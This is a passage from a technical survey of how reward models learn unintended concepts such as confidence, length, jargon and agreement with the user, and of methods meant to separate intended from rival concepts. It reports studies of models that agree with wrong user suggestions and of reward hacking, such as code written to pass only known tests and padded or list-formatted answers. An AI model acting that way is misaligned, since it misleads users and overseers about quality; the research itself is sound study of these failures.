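*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the worked example on real reward models. It tested five models, four of them at or near the top of RewardBench 2, on questions with known answers. One version of an answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the other stated it directly. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly. The hedge adds seven words, so a bias against longer answers might account for a little of the difference.

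Length had different effects on different models. Using school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but often chose the correct solution when it was padded. On a test where correct answers happened to be longer, this model would have seemed to recognise correctness. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

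Fein and colleagues also tested agreement with the user. For each reward model, they used only the questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the model gave its highest score to the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests the right answer | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
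| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

The AllenAI model gave its highest score to nearly every correct suggestion and to more than half of the wrong ones, so it rewards agreement. The DeBERTa model is harder to interpret because even a correct suggestion reduced its accuracy from 100% to 60%, which rewarding agreement cannot explain. Its rankings may be unstable, so that almost any change to the prompt would have altered many of them.

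### Why average scores mislead

When a developer compares a reward model's average score for labeled answers that have an attribute with its average for those that don't, the difference includes both the effect of the attribute and the effect of everything that tends to occur with it in those answers.

Suppose a reward model ignores whether a film review is positive but deducts 0.5 points if it contains typing errors. If 80% of the negative reviews and 20% of the positive ones contain errors, the negative reviews lose 0.4 points on average and the positive ones 0.1. Comparing the average scores would then suggest that the model prefers positive reviews by 0.3 points, although it has no such preference. Adding more reviews with the same error rates would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

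The quantity of interest is the causal effect of the attribute, which is how much the score changes when that attribute alone changes. Let $Y(1)$ be an answer with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the same answer without it. The average effect on the reward $R$ is

$$\tau=\mathbb E\big[R(Y(1))-R(Y(0))\big].$$

A data set normally contains only one version of each answer, so somebody has to write the other. Language models make this easy, but they also change things they weren't asked to change.

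### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) solves much of this problem by rewriting each text twice. Suppose an attribute really adds 1.0 points to a text's score, and every original text contains typing errors. The rewriter corrects these errors whenever it rewrites a text, which raises the score by 0.5. The table shows the scores of two texts that differ only in this attribute, with the original that lacks it set at 0.

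| Original text | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lacks the attribute | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

When the original has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and fixes the errors, so the score falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the estimated effect is 0.5. When the original lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and fixes the errors, and the estimated effect is 1.5. The two mistakes would cancel in an equal mix of such texts. But if 80% of the originals had the attribute, the average would be $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1.5=0.7$.

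The second rewrite restores the attribute to its original state. There are no errors left to fix, so the score now changes only because of the attribute. RATE ignores the original's score and compares the two rewrites, both of which are free of errors, and gets 1.0 in either direction. If $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of text $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, the estimate for a text that starts with the attribute is

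$$\delta=R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

For a text that starts without it, the estimate is $R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1))-R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the causal effect under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unrequested changes follow the same distribution whether it is adding or removing the attribute. If the rewriter lengthened texts when adding the attribute but not when removing it, RATE would count the effect of the extra length as part of the attribute's effect. The other is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the features that rewriting may disturb and one for everything else, including the attribute. If the attribute raised the reward by 1.0 points in a text with errors but by 1.5 in a clean one, RATE would give an estimate of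 1.5, because it compares only clean texts.

Under these assumptions, the two rewrites score $A(0)+B(\xi')$ and $A(1)+B(\xi'')$, where $A$ contains the attribute's contribution and $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the features that the rewriter disturbed. Since $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, the $B$ terms cancel on average and leave $A(1)-A(0)$. The original text has not been through the rewriter, so its $B$ term need not cancel with that of a rewrite.

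The assumption about direction is worth checking for each attribute. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a judge gave simple rewrites an average quality score of 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature and 8.0 when they removed one. A more elaborate procedure raised the score for removals to 9.3.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite started with a consonant, had no errors and scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As the experimenters added more errors, the estimates from comparing averages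 and from using a single rewrite moved further from zero, but RATE's estimate stayed close to it.

On several leading reward models of the time, comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases in another, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than it appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

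These results do not conflict with those of Fein and colleagues, who found length effects in controlled comparisons but tested different models. In most of those models, the effect was a penalty for length. Longer answers often contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this makes some of the correlation between length and reward legitimate, and that no method should remove that part.

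Showing that an attribute causally affects a reward model's score doesn't show that the model has learned the wrong concept, since people may value the attribute too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore used double rewrites to make 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, and had three people judge each pair. The four reward models strongly favoured answers laid out as lists, but so did people, and the models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and answers full of jargon, the choices differed on more than half.

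Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined these reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This small imbalance might have been enough to teach the models a preference for jargon, but the data do not prove that it did. Developers can also train models on pairs like these to weaken such preferences.

### Regression on labelled features

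Rewriting tests one attribute at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, estimated the effects of many features together from existing texts. They used the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended, and the other 17 were possible rivals, such as eloquence. They then fitted the reward model's scores with

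$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_k\beta_k\,t_k+\varepsilon,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ allows for differences between prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_k$ estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues compared an earlier reward model with a later one whose training data also included HH-RLHF. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Adding HH-RLHF had therefore moved the reward model towards harmlessness, an intended concept, and away from eloquence, a rival, although the later model still rewarded eloquence.

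The later model still disagreed with the annotators on 26% of the pairs. Many of these disagreements may be due to doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the annotators' on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with the annotators, compared with 86% where both agreed with them. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also share some mistakes.

To check how much tone matters, the researchers had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style. Agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made a rejected text more positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by about 12%.

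Like training on preference data, regression cannot divide the credit between two features that always occur together. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. This makes the remaining estimates more stable but leaves out the features that coincide most closely with others. A rewriting test can handle these features because it creates examples that have one feature without the other. Regression also cannot account for features that nobody labelled. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed with the language model that assigned them.

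### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

A saliency map can suggest a rival concept the developer had not considered, but it cannot show how the model uses the parts of the input it highlights. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps to form hypotheses about reward models, then tested those hypotheses on handmade inputs.

In one experiment, an agent moved through a small grid towards a goal square and earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The reward model received images from before and after each move. It predicted the reward accurately, but a saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the later image. This was odd because the agent hides the goal when it covers it, so the later image alone does not show where the goal was.

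Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave 0 whenever a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. In training, the goal was out of sight only when the agent was on top of it, so this rule gave the correct reward. They then made images for which the rule gave the wrong reward. With no goal anywhere in the grid, the model's output was close to 1, although the correct reward was 0. With two goals and the agent covering one of them, the output was close to 0 when it should have been 1.

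Even so, a policy trained on this reward model did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, including in a grid with two goals. In that grid, the reward model gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the policy would fail if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, because the reward model would favour going to that object. Testing a reward model's scores can reveal that it learned the wrong concept without showing whether this will affect behaviour in a particular environment.

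A similar shortcut appeared in the video game Seaquest, where the saliency map highlighted the score display. The display changes as soon as the player earns a point, so a reward model can predict the reward from that change alone. In the game Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the reward model relied mostly on the position of the ball. Removing the display made the Seaquest model's output much noisier but did not change the Breakout model's output. A policy trained on the noisy Seaquest rewards still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

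### Looking for rivals that nobody has named

Saliency maps work best when the parts of an input are easy to recognize, such as a ball or a score display. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that predict the labels in a data set, such as particular phrases, length thresholds or the number of items in a list. If a trained classifier is available, a further stage checks whether the classifier relies on these features.

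The search found several shortcuts in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, without anyone specifying what to look for. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the verdict every time they occurred. In another part, nine of the ten strongest features concerned the length or formatting of the rejected answers. A reward model could get many of these pairs right without judging safety or relevance. The search did not test whether any reward model does this, but it produced a list of rival concepts, and researchers could write test cases that separate them from the intended ones.

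An automatic search can find only features it can describe. Simpler methods that look for single words or short phrases would miss most of the features in RewardBench 2, such as the number of list items. Some rival concepts are even harder to describe, such as the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, compared with the others in the group. In every reward model they tested, the score correlated with typicality for at least some of these language models, either positively or negatively, with a strength of 0.2 to 0.4. Such a style has no short description, and a person comparing two answers might not notice it.

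## Training changes that separate the concepts

The pairs of answers that test whether a reward model rewards confidence can also serve as training data. In the worked example, the original comparisons determine only the sum of the weights on correctness and confidence, $w_a+w_b\approx2.2$. Finding each weight requires a second equation, which more labels of the same kind cannot supply. It may come from rewritten answers, annotators' reasons, differences between data sources, or assumptions about how the data arose. In midtraining, it comes from documents about the designers' values. Each method can separate the concepts only as well as its extra information distinguishes them.

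### Pairs that change one attribute

Crome, the Google DeepMind method that Srivastava and colleagues built on the causal graph described earlier, adds rewritten answers to the training data. The graph's main assumption is that the true reward $R^*$ for an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ depends on its causal attributes $C(A)$ and not on spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as length:

$$R^*\perp SP(A)\mid Q,\,C(A).$$

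Crome therefore needs a list of causal attributes but no list of spurious ones, which would be much longer and probably incomplete.

A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the causal attributes and then rewrites answers to make one of them better or worse. The better version counts as preferred. In the worked example, the model might add an error to a correct, confident answer without changing the tone. This compares $(1,1)$ with $(0,1)$, so if 90% of the labels are for the correct version, $w_a\approx2.2$, which leaves $w_b\approx0$.

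Rewriting an answer usually changes more than one attribute. A clearer answer may also be longer, which could teach the model to reward length. To counter this, Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so any remaining difference in length or tone should not affect the reward. The pair $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the tie implies $w_b=0$.

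The training loss combines both kinds of pair:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda=1$. The loss on a tied pair is lowest at $\Delta=0$, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.20 at $\Delta=2.2$.

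A model could satisfy the ties and still reward confidence by detecting answers that miss the question, giving them all the same low score, and rewarding confidence in the rest. The ties still helped in practice, since models trained with some form of tied pair did better than models trained on the upgraded and degraded answers alone.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that adds simpler artificial pairs. Across six combinations of base model and reward-model type, Crome's average accuracy on RewardBench was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's (the abstract gives the top figure as 5.4). Most of the gain came from the safety and reasoning questions. On the hardest chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

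On reWordBench, the largest Crome model was more accurate than the other models tested on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording. Rewording still lowered its accuracy by 19.8% from its RewardBench level, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its lead came from being more accurate before the rewording. When Crome and RRM each chose the best of 32 candidate answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45% of cases and RRM's better in 22%, although GPT-4 may have its own biases.

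Crome's weak point is its list of causal attributes. If the language model that writes the list includes an authoritative tone, Crome will produce clean pairs that reward that tone. The language model also cannot reliably insert or correct errors in subjects where its knowledge is poor. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT, the gain over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining gain as a sign that Crome's strength comes from the causal method and not just from the knowledge of the model that writes the pairs. That seems fair, but the model's knowledge apparently accounts for a good part of the original gain.

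Their theorem still has this dependence. It shows that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so having many unknown ones need not be a problem. But it assumes that the causal attributes are correctly identified, that each rewrite is a perfect counterfactual, and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The example of clarity and length violates the last assumption.

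### Reasons given with the labels

Annotators can also explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses these explanations to train reward models for simulated robots. In one set of tasks, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube is always the same colour, so a reward model can fit every comparison using colour alone.

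Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each recorded attempt by a vector $\phi$ and each reason, such as "the cube is larger", by a vector $\psi$ from a fixed language encoder. It splits the first vector into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

The part along the reason and the remainder both contribute to the reward, but training pushes the part along the reason to account for the annotator's preference. A strict version of ReCouPLe also pushes the remainder to contribute the same reward to both attempts. A looser version only pushes the remainder's contribution to differ less between the two attempts than the contribution of the part along the reason.

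Hwang and colleagues then reversed the misleading link by swapping the colours of the cubes or, in another set of tasks, the background colours that had distinguished good attempts from bad ones. The table shows how often each image-based reward model ranked two attempts correctly.

| Test | Ordinary, one task | Ordinary, several tasks | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
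| Pick up larger cube, trained on 2 tasks | 16.7% | 16.7% | 70.7% | 43.3% |
| Pick up larger cube, trained on 4 tasks | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Push object, backgrounds swapped | 23.3% | 36.7% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Push object past wall, backgrounds swapped | 11.3% | 22.7% | 76.0% | 90.0% |

The ordinary models often scored far below 50%, so they had followed colour and not just lost accuracy. With reasons, most scores rose well above 50%.

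The training tasks also helped the reasons separate size from colour. The part of the network that produces $\phi$ is still learning, so if size and colour always coincide, it can place colour along the direction for "the cube is larger" as easily as size. The tasks discouraged this by reversing the link between colour and size. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to push it. The same direction had to account for the preferences in both tasks, which colour can do only if the network also distinguishes the tasks. The reversal also helped ordinary training, as the rise from 16.7% to 53.3% shows. The main comparisons use reasons only with several tasks, so they do not show how much a reason would help in a single task where size and colour always coincide.

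Not every label needs a reason. In a version of the cube experiment without images, the strict method scored 82.0% on the picking task with swapped colours when every comparison had a reason, and 78.3% when only a quarter did. Ordinary training scored 54.0% on the same task. Varying the wording of the reasons raised the score to 86.7%.

In all these experiments, a program generated the reasons from the true reward, so they were more reliable than reasons written by people would be. An annotator swayed by a response's confident tone may sincerely write "because it is accurate", and the reason would then repeat the mistake in the label.

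### Several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to use differences between data sources, called environments, without being given any reasons. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The link between cows and grass therefore varies by country, while cows should be linked to their shape equally in both. Developers usually shuffle such collections together, which destroys this evidence.

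Colored MNIST, the set of red and green digits described earlier, is the standard test. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the label indicates whether a digit is below five, but a random 25% of labels are wrong, so no rule based on shape can match more than 75% of them.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
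| Judge by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

When ordinary training pools the two environments, colour matches the label 85% of the time, and the model relies mainly on colour. Every combination of shape and colour occurs in the data, so this reliance isn't due to a lack of overlap. Even with unlimited data, the model would still use colour, because colour helps predict which labels are wrong and shape does not.

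IRM searches for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every environment at once. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every }e.$$

This is very hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation, IRMv1. It treats $\Phi$ as the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and minimises

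$$\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

The penalty is zero if slightly raising or lowering the multiplier would not reduce the loss in any environment. A model that classifies by colour and has learned from the pooled data to be 85% confident has log-odds of 1.73. The correct log-odds are 1.39 in the first environment, which requires a multiplier of 0.80, and 2.20 in the second, which requires 1.27, so the penalty is positive in both. A model that classifies by shape with 75% confidence has log-odds of 1.10, which is correct in both environments, so its penalty is zero. In the original experiment, models trained with IRM classified about 67% of the test images correctly, compared with about 17% for models trained in the ordinary way.

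Now suppose that colour matches the label perfectly in both training environments. The same colour rule is then best in both, so it satisfies the constraint, and IRM will choose it because it predicts better than shape. Colour would also satisfy the constraint if it were right 85% of the time in each environment. In the worked example, a second team of annotators whose comparisons also always pair correctness with confidence would only give $w_a+w_b\approx2.2$ again.

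*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, states this assumption explicitly and creates its training environments by varying the strength of the misleading correlations. This is a reasonable way to study IRM, but a developer who can do it has already identified the rival concept and could use more direct methods.

Small differences between environments may not be enough either. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the difference between environments by a number $\gamma$ and find that, under certain conditions, the amount of data needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples it. They also construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm could, assuming that a certain other problem is hard.

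Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has a mixed record at best in practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of colour and shape in Colored MNIST, making colour the stable property and shape the misleading one. This is the same problem in the abstract, yet IRMv1's failures were clearest there. Its success on the original version therefore depended partly on how the network processes digits and colours. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried IRM on another coloured version of the digits, with two ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either, whereas removing the colour from the images worked perfectly.

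David Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now accepts much of this criticism. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he writes that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ordinary training "was limited", and that a simple label carries too few bits to determine the mechanism behind it. A preference between two answers carries at most one bit. He also finds no general method for choosing environments. He still defends the principle that truth can be recognized because it stays the same across situations, and proposes using language models to test for this at inference time.

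### Splitting the representation

Different annotators can serve as different environments. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) consider several annotators whose rewards each depend on some of the hidden factors behind a text. For example, one annotator might care about correctness and length, and another about correctness and politeness, so the factor they share is correctness. Ng and colleagues prove that the shared factors are identifiable from the annotators' rewards, meaning that they can be recovered up to a reversible re-encoding.

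The theorem assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors, and that both the texts and the weights vary enough. To conclude that the shared factors are the intended ones, it must also assume that every annotator cares about all the intended factors and that no spurious factor influences every annotator. If all annotators like a confident tone, confidence is a shared factor too, and the method cannot distinguish it from correctness. Adding annotators helps only if some of them don't share that preference.

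A second theorem covers the case where the developer can measure the rival concept, for instance by recording the length of each answer. It assumes that a reversible process generates the text from hidden factors, and that changing the measured value changes the probability of every event that involves the spurious factors. The remaining factors are then identifiable without annotators having to judge cases that separate the concepts.

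The difficulty is that the theorem defines the remaining factors as those statistically independent of $S$. If correct answers in the data tend to be confident and $S$ measures confidence, correctness is not independent of $S$ and so counts as spurious. In the worked example, the representation would lose both concepts. The guarantee is therefore useful when the rival concept affects preferences but is unrelated to what the designers want, and it fails when the two coincide.

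Ng and colleagues used this theorem to build CARD, a method that trains a network to encode texts in two parts and penalises any dependence between one part and $S$. They tested it on shoe reviews in which positive reviews went with mentions of colour and negative ones with mentions of size. When they varied this link, CARD's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a second test, with the misleading phrase "Yes, you are right", the worst accuracies were 63% for CARD and 47% for the ordinary model. The small language models CARD used may be the main reason these scores are low, since in the second test it stayed within five points of a model trained on data without the phrase.

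*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which uses only the usual preference labels. Its encoder divides a language model's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$, and CausalRM calculates the reward from $z^c$ alone. A second scorer learns to predict the annotators' choices from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder learns to make it fail. Another component reconstructs the original summary from both parts, to discourage the encoder from throwing information away. A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ holds.

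This arrangement cannot separate two concepts that coincide perfectly. If a confident tone always accompanied correctness, for example, it would predict the annotators' choices equally well. The encoder would then have to remove tone from $z^{nc}$, and the need to reconstruct the summary would push it into $z^c$. The designers intend $z^c$ to be causal, but the training labels only require it to be predictive.

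CausalRM does seem to help when the concepts coincide only partially. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. For CausalRM, the drop was 1.7 points. If the phrase was added independently to each answer, 32% of the training pairs had it in both answers or neither, and 4% had it only in the rejected answer. The labels therefore contained considerable evidence against relying on the phrase, and CausalRM used that evidence better than the ordinary model did.

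Yang and colleagues report that their modified reward model was 85.6% accurate on unfamiliar mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for the ordinary model. They also report that the average score it gives barely changes with the length of an answer, but this comparison of averages can mislead in the way that RATE was designed to correct.

### What identifiability theorems for concepts assume

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove a more general theorem in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. They treat a simple concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden space. Each text or image comes from a point $Z$ in that space, and the inner product $\langle a,Z\rangle$ is the degree to which the concept applies to it. Their main result is that $n$ such concepts are identifiable from data collected in $n+2$ environments. Earlier theorems usually needed about as many environments as the hidden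 space has dimensions, which could be thousands.

The result has several conditions:

- Different hidden points always produce different texts or images, and they do so smoothly.
- The directions of the concepts are linearly independent, so no concept is a weighted sum of the others.
- Besides a general collection, there are data sets that somebody has selected, perhaps imprecisely, for particular values of the concepts.
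- These selections are varied enough to tell the concepts apart.

The theorem reduces the number of environments a developer needs. For correctness and confidence, $n=2$ and four environments could be enough. But someone still has to select texts by correctness separately from confidence. If the texts selected for being correct are always the ones that would have been selected for sounding confident, the data sets can't be used to separate the two concepts.

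Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem determines the concepts only up to their order, scale and zero point. The developer learns that there are two concepts and how each applies to every text, but not which one is correctness. A few well-chosen examples might be enough to identify it.

### Right predictions from wrongly assigned concepts

Some developers try to avoid the problem by making a model calculate its verdict from named concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues show how this can go wrong in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. In their example, a model is given two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. One part of the model recognises the digits, and another applies the rule for odd sums. But the first part could report 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one. This wouldn't change whether the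 sum was odd, so the final answers would all be correct even though the model had labelled a 7 as a 1.

Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a model makes the right decisions in training but confuses the concepts behind them. For example, a self-driving car might confuse pedestrians with red lights because it has to stop for both. The confusion matters when another decision depends on which one is present.

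The ambiguity is far worse when the model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 reasoning shortcuts if the developer supplies the rule and about 100,000 if the model learns it. Suppose every training pair is two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model could recognise only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), and subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answer, 0 or 1, for every training pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a possible answer.

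Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the right concepts and rule can be identified, up to reordering and relabelling, if none of the simplest shortcuts exist. They assume that each input determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that spreading probability across concepts cannot make the model's answer more confident. In experiments, popular remedies often failed to meet the conditions, even when combined.

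Reward models that add up separate scores for accuracy, clarity and other qualities could have the same fault. The total might match the annotators' choices while the score named "accuracy" tracks confidence. Checking the total would not reveal this, and a developer who later increased the weight on "accuracy" would make the model reward confidence more.

### Training for consistency

If a developer knows that some change to a prompt should not affect the answer, they can train a model to respond the same way with and without the change. The target in this consistency training is usually the model's own response to the unchanged prompt, so it needs no new labels. Experiments so far have used models that write answers, but the same idea applies to the scores that reward models give.

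Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. One group was trained on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked whether it was right. The user was always right and the model always agreed, so the data fit both "agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user". Many of these models also agreed with wrong answers.

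Consistency training usually made models wrongly agree more often, and only 25% of 174 runs reduced the rate. Matching the network's internal activity on the two versions of a prompt raised the rate by an average of 18.8 points, and matching the written answers raised it by 10.0 points. This is probably because the models already wrongly agreed in their responses to the plain prompts, so the training spread that behavior further.

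The same two methods cut reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, by about 50 points. In a third group, where the models had learned a misleading link between a restaurant review's topic and its rating, only half the runs helped. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and entrenches behaviour that is already stable. On that account, it would entrench a rival concept that a model had thoroughly learned.

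The harm to agreement was concentrated in base models. Among the Llama models, wrong agreement rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models and hardly changed in those already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work that reported benefits had also started from models whose answers to plain prompts were mostly sound.

Even when consistency training works, the model may learn a different concept from the one its developers intended. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two instruction-tuned models to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods they tried made the models follow wrong hints less often. But correct hints lost about as much influence, so the models had learned to ignore hints rather than to distinguish correct ones from wrong ones. The effect also depended on where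 the hint appeared. Training had always placed it before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors.

Earlier evaluations of these methods used only wrong hints. Ignoring a wrong hint and recognizing that it is wrong lead to the same answer, so the tests could not distinguish the two. Gupta and colleagues changed one method's training targets to account for whether the hint was correct, but this mainly weakened the method's effect on all hints.

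## Keeping several candidate concepts and asking which is meant

If a developer cannot tell from the data whether a reward model will track correctness or confidence, they can train several reward models that all fit the comparisons, find answers that the models score differently, and ask a person about those answers. Until the person replies, the system can act cautiously wherever the models' scores differ.

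In the worked example, the correctness model and the confidence model would be enough, because they disagree about a correct, hesitant answer and a wrong, confident one, so the developer can tell what to ask. The hard part is obtaining models that differ in this way.

### Plain ensembles

The simplest method is to train the same kind of model several times with different random seeds, which determine such things as the starting weights. The resulting models are called an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much reward models trained this way differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

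The 25 models performed almost equally well on data like the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more when one reward model picked the best of several new summaries and the others scored its choice. Models from the same pretraining run rated the choice somewhat lower than the model that had picked it, and models from other runs rated it much lower. Given 16 candidate summaries, two models from different runs picked different winners more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the models increased the disagreement.

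Averaging the scores of five reward models improved the results. When the largest of these models chose summaries, an even larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. The larger model was trained on the same preferences, so it might share some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also favoured the ensembles but detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

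Some reward hacking survived in every ensemble. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. The members of the ensemble rewarded the same patterns, so averaging their scores could not remove them.

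The example with two weights shows how this can happen. If both weights start close to zero, gradient descent gives every ensemble member nearly the same weights on correctness and confidence. If confidence has a larger scale, they all prefer the wrong, confident answer. New seeds change the starting point but leave the rest of the inductive bias in place. Different pretraining changes more of it, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found.

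### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate what an ensemble can detect from what it cannot. Suppose that member $j$ makes an error $c+u_j$ on an answer, where all members share $c$ and each has its own independent $u_j$. For $J$ members,

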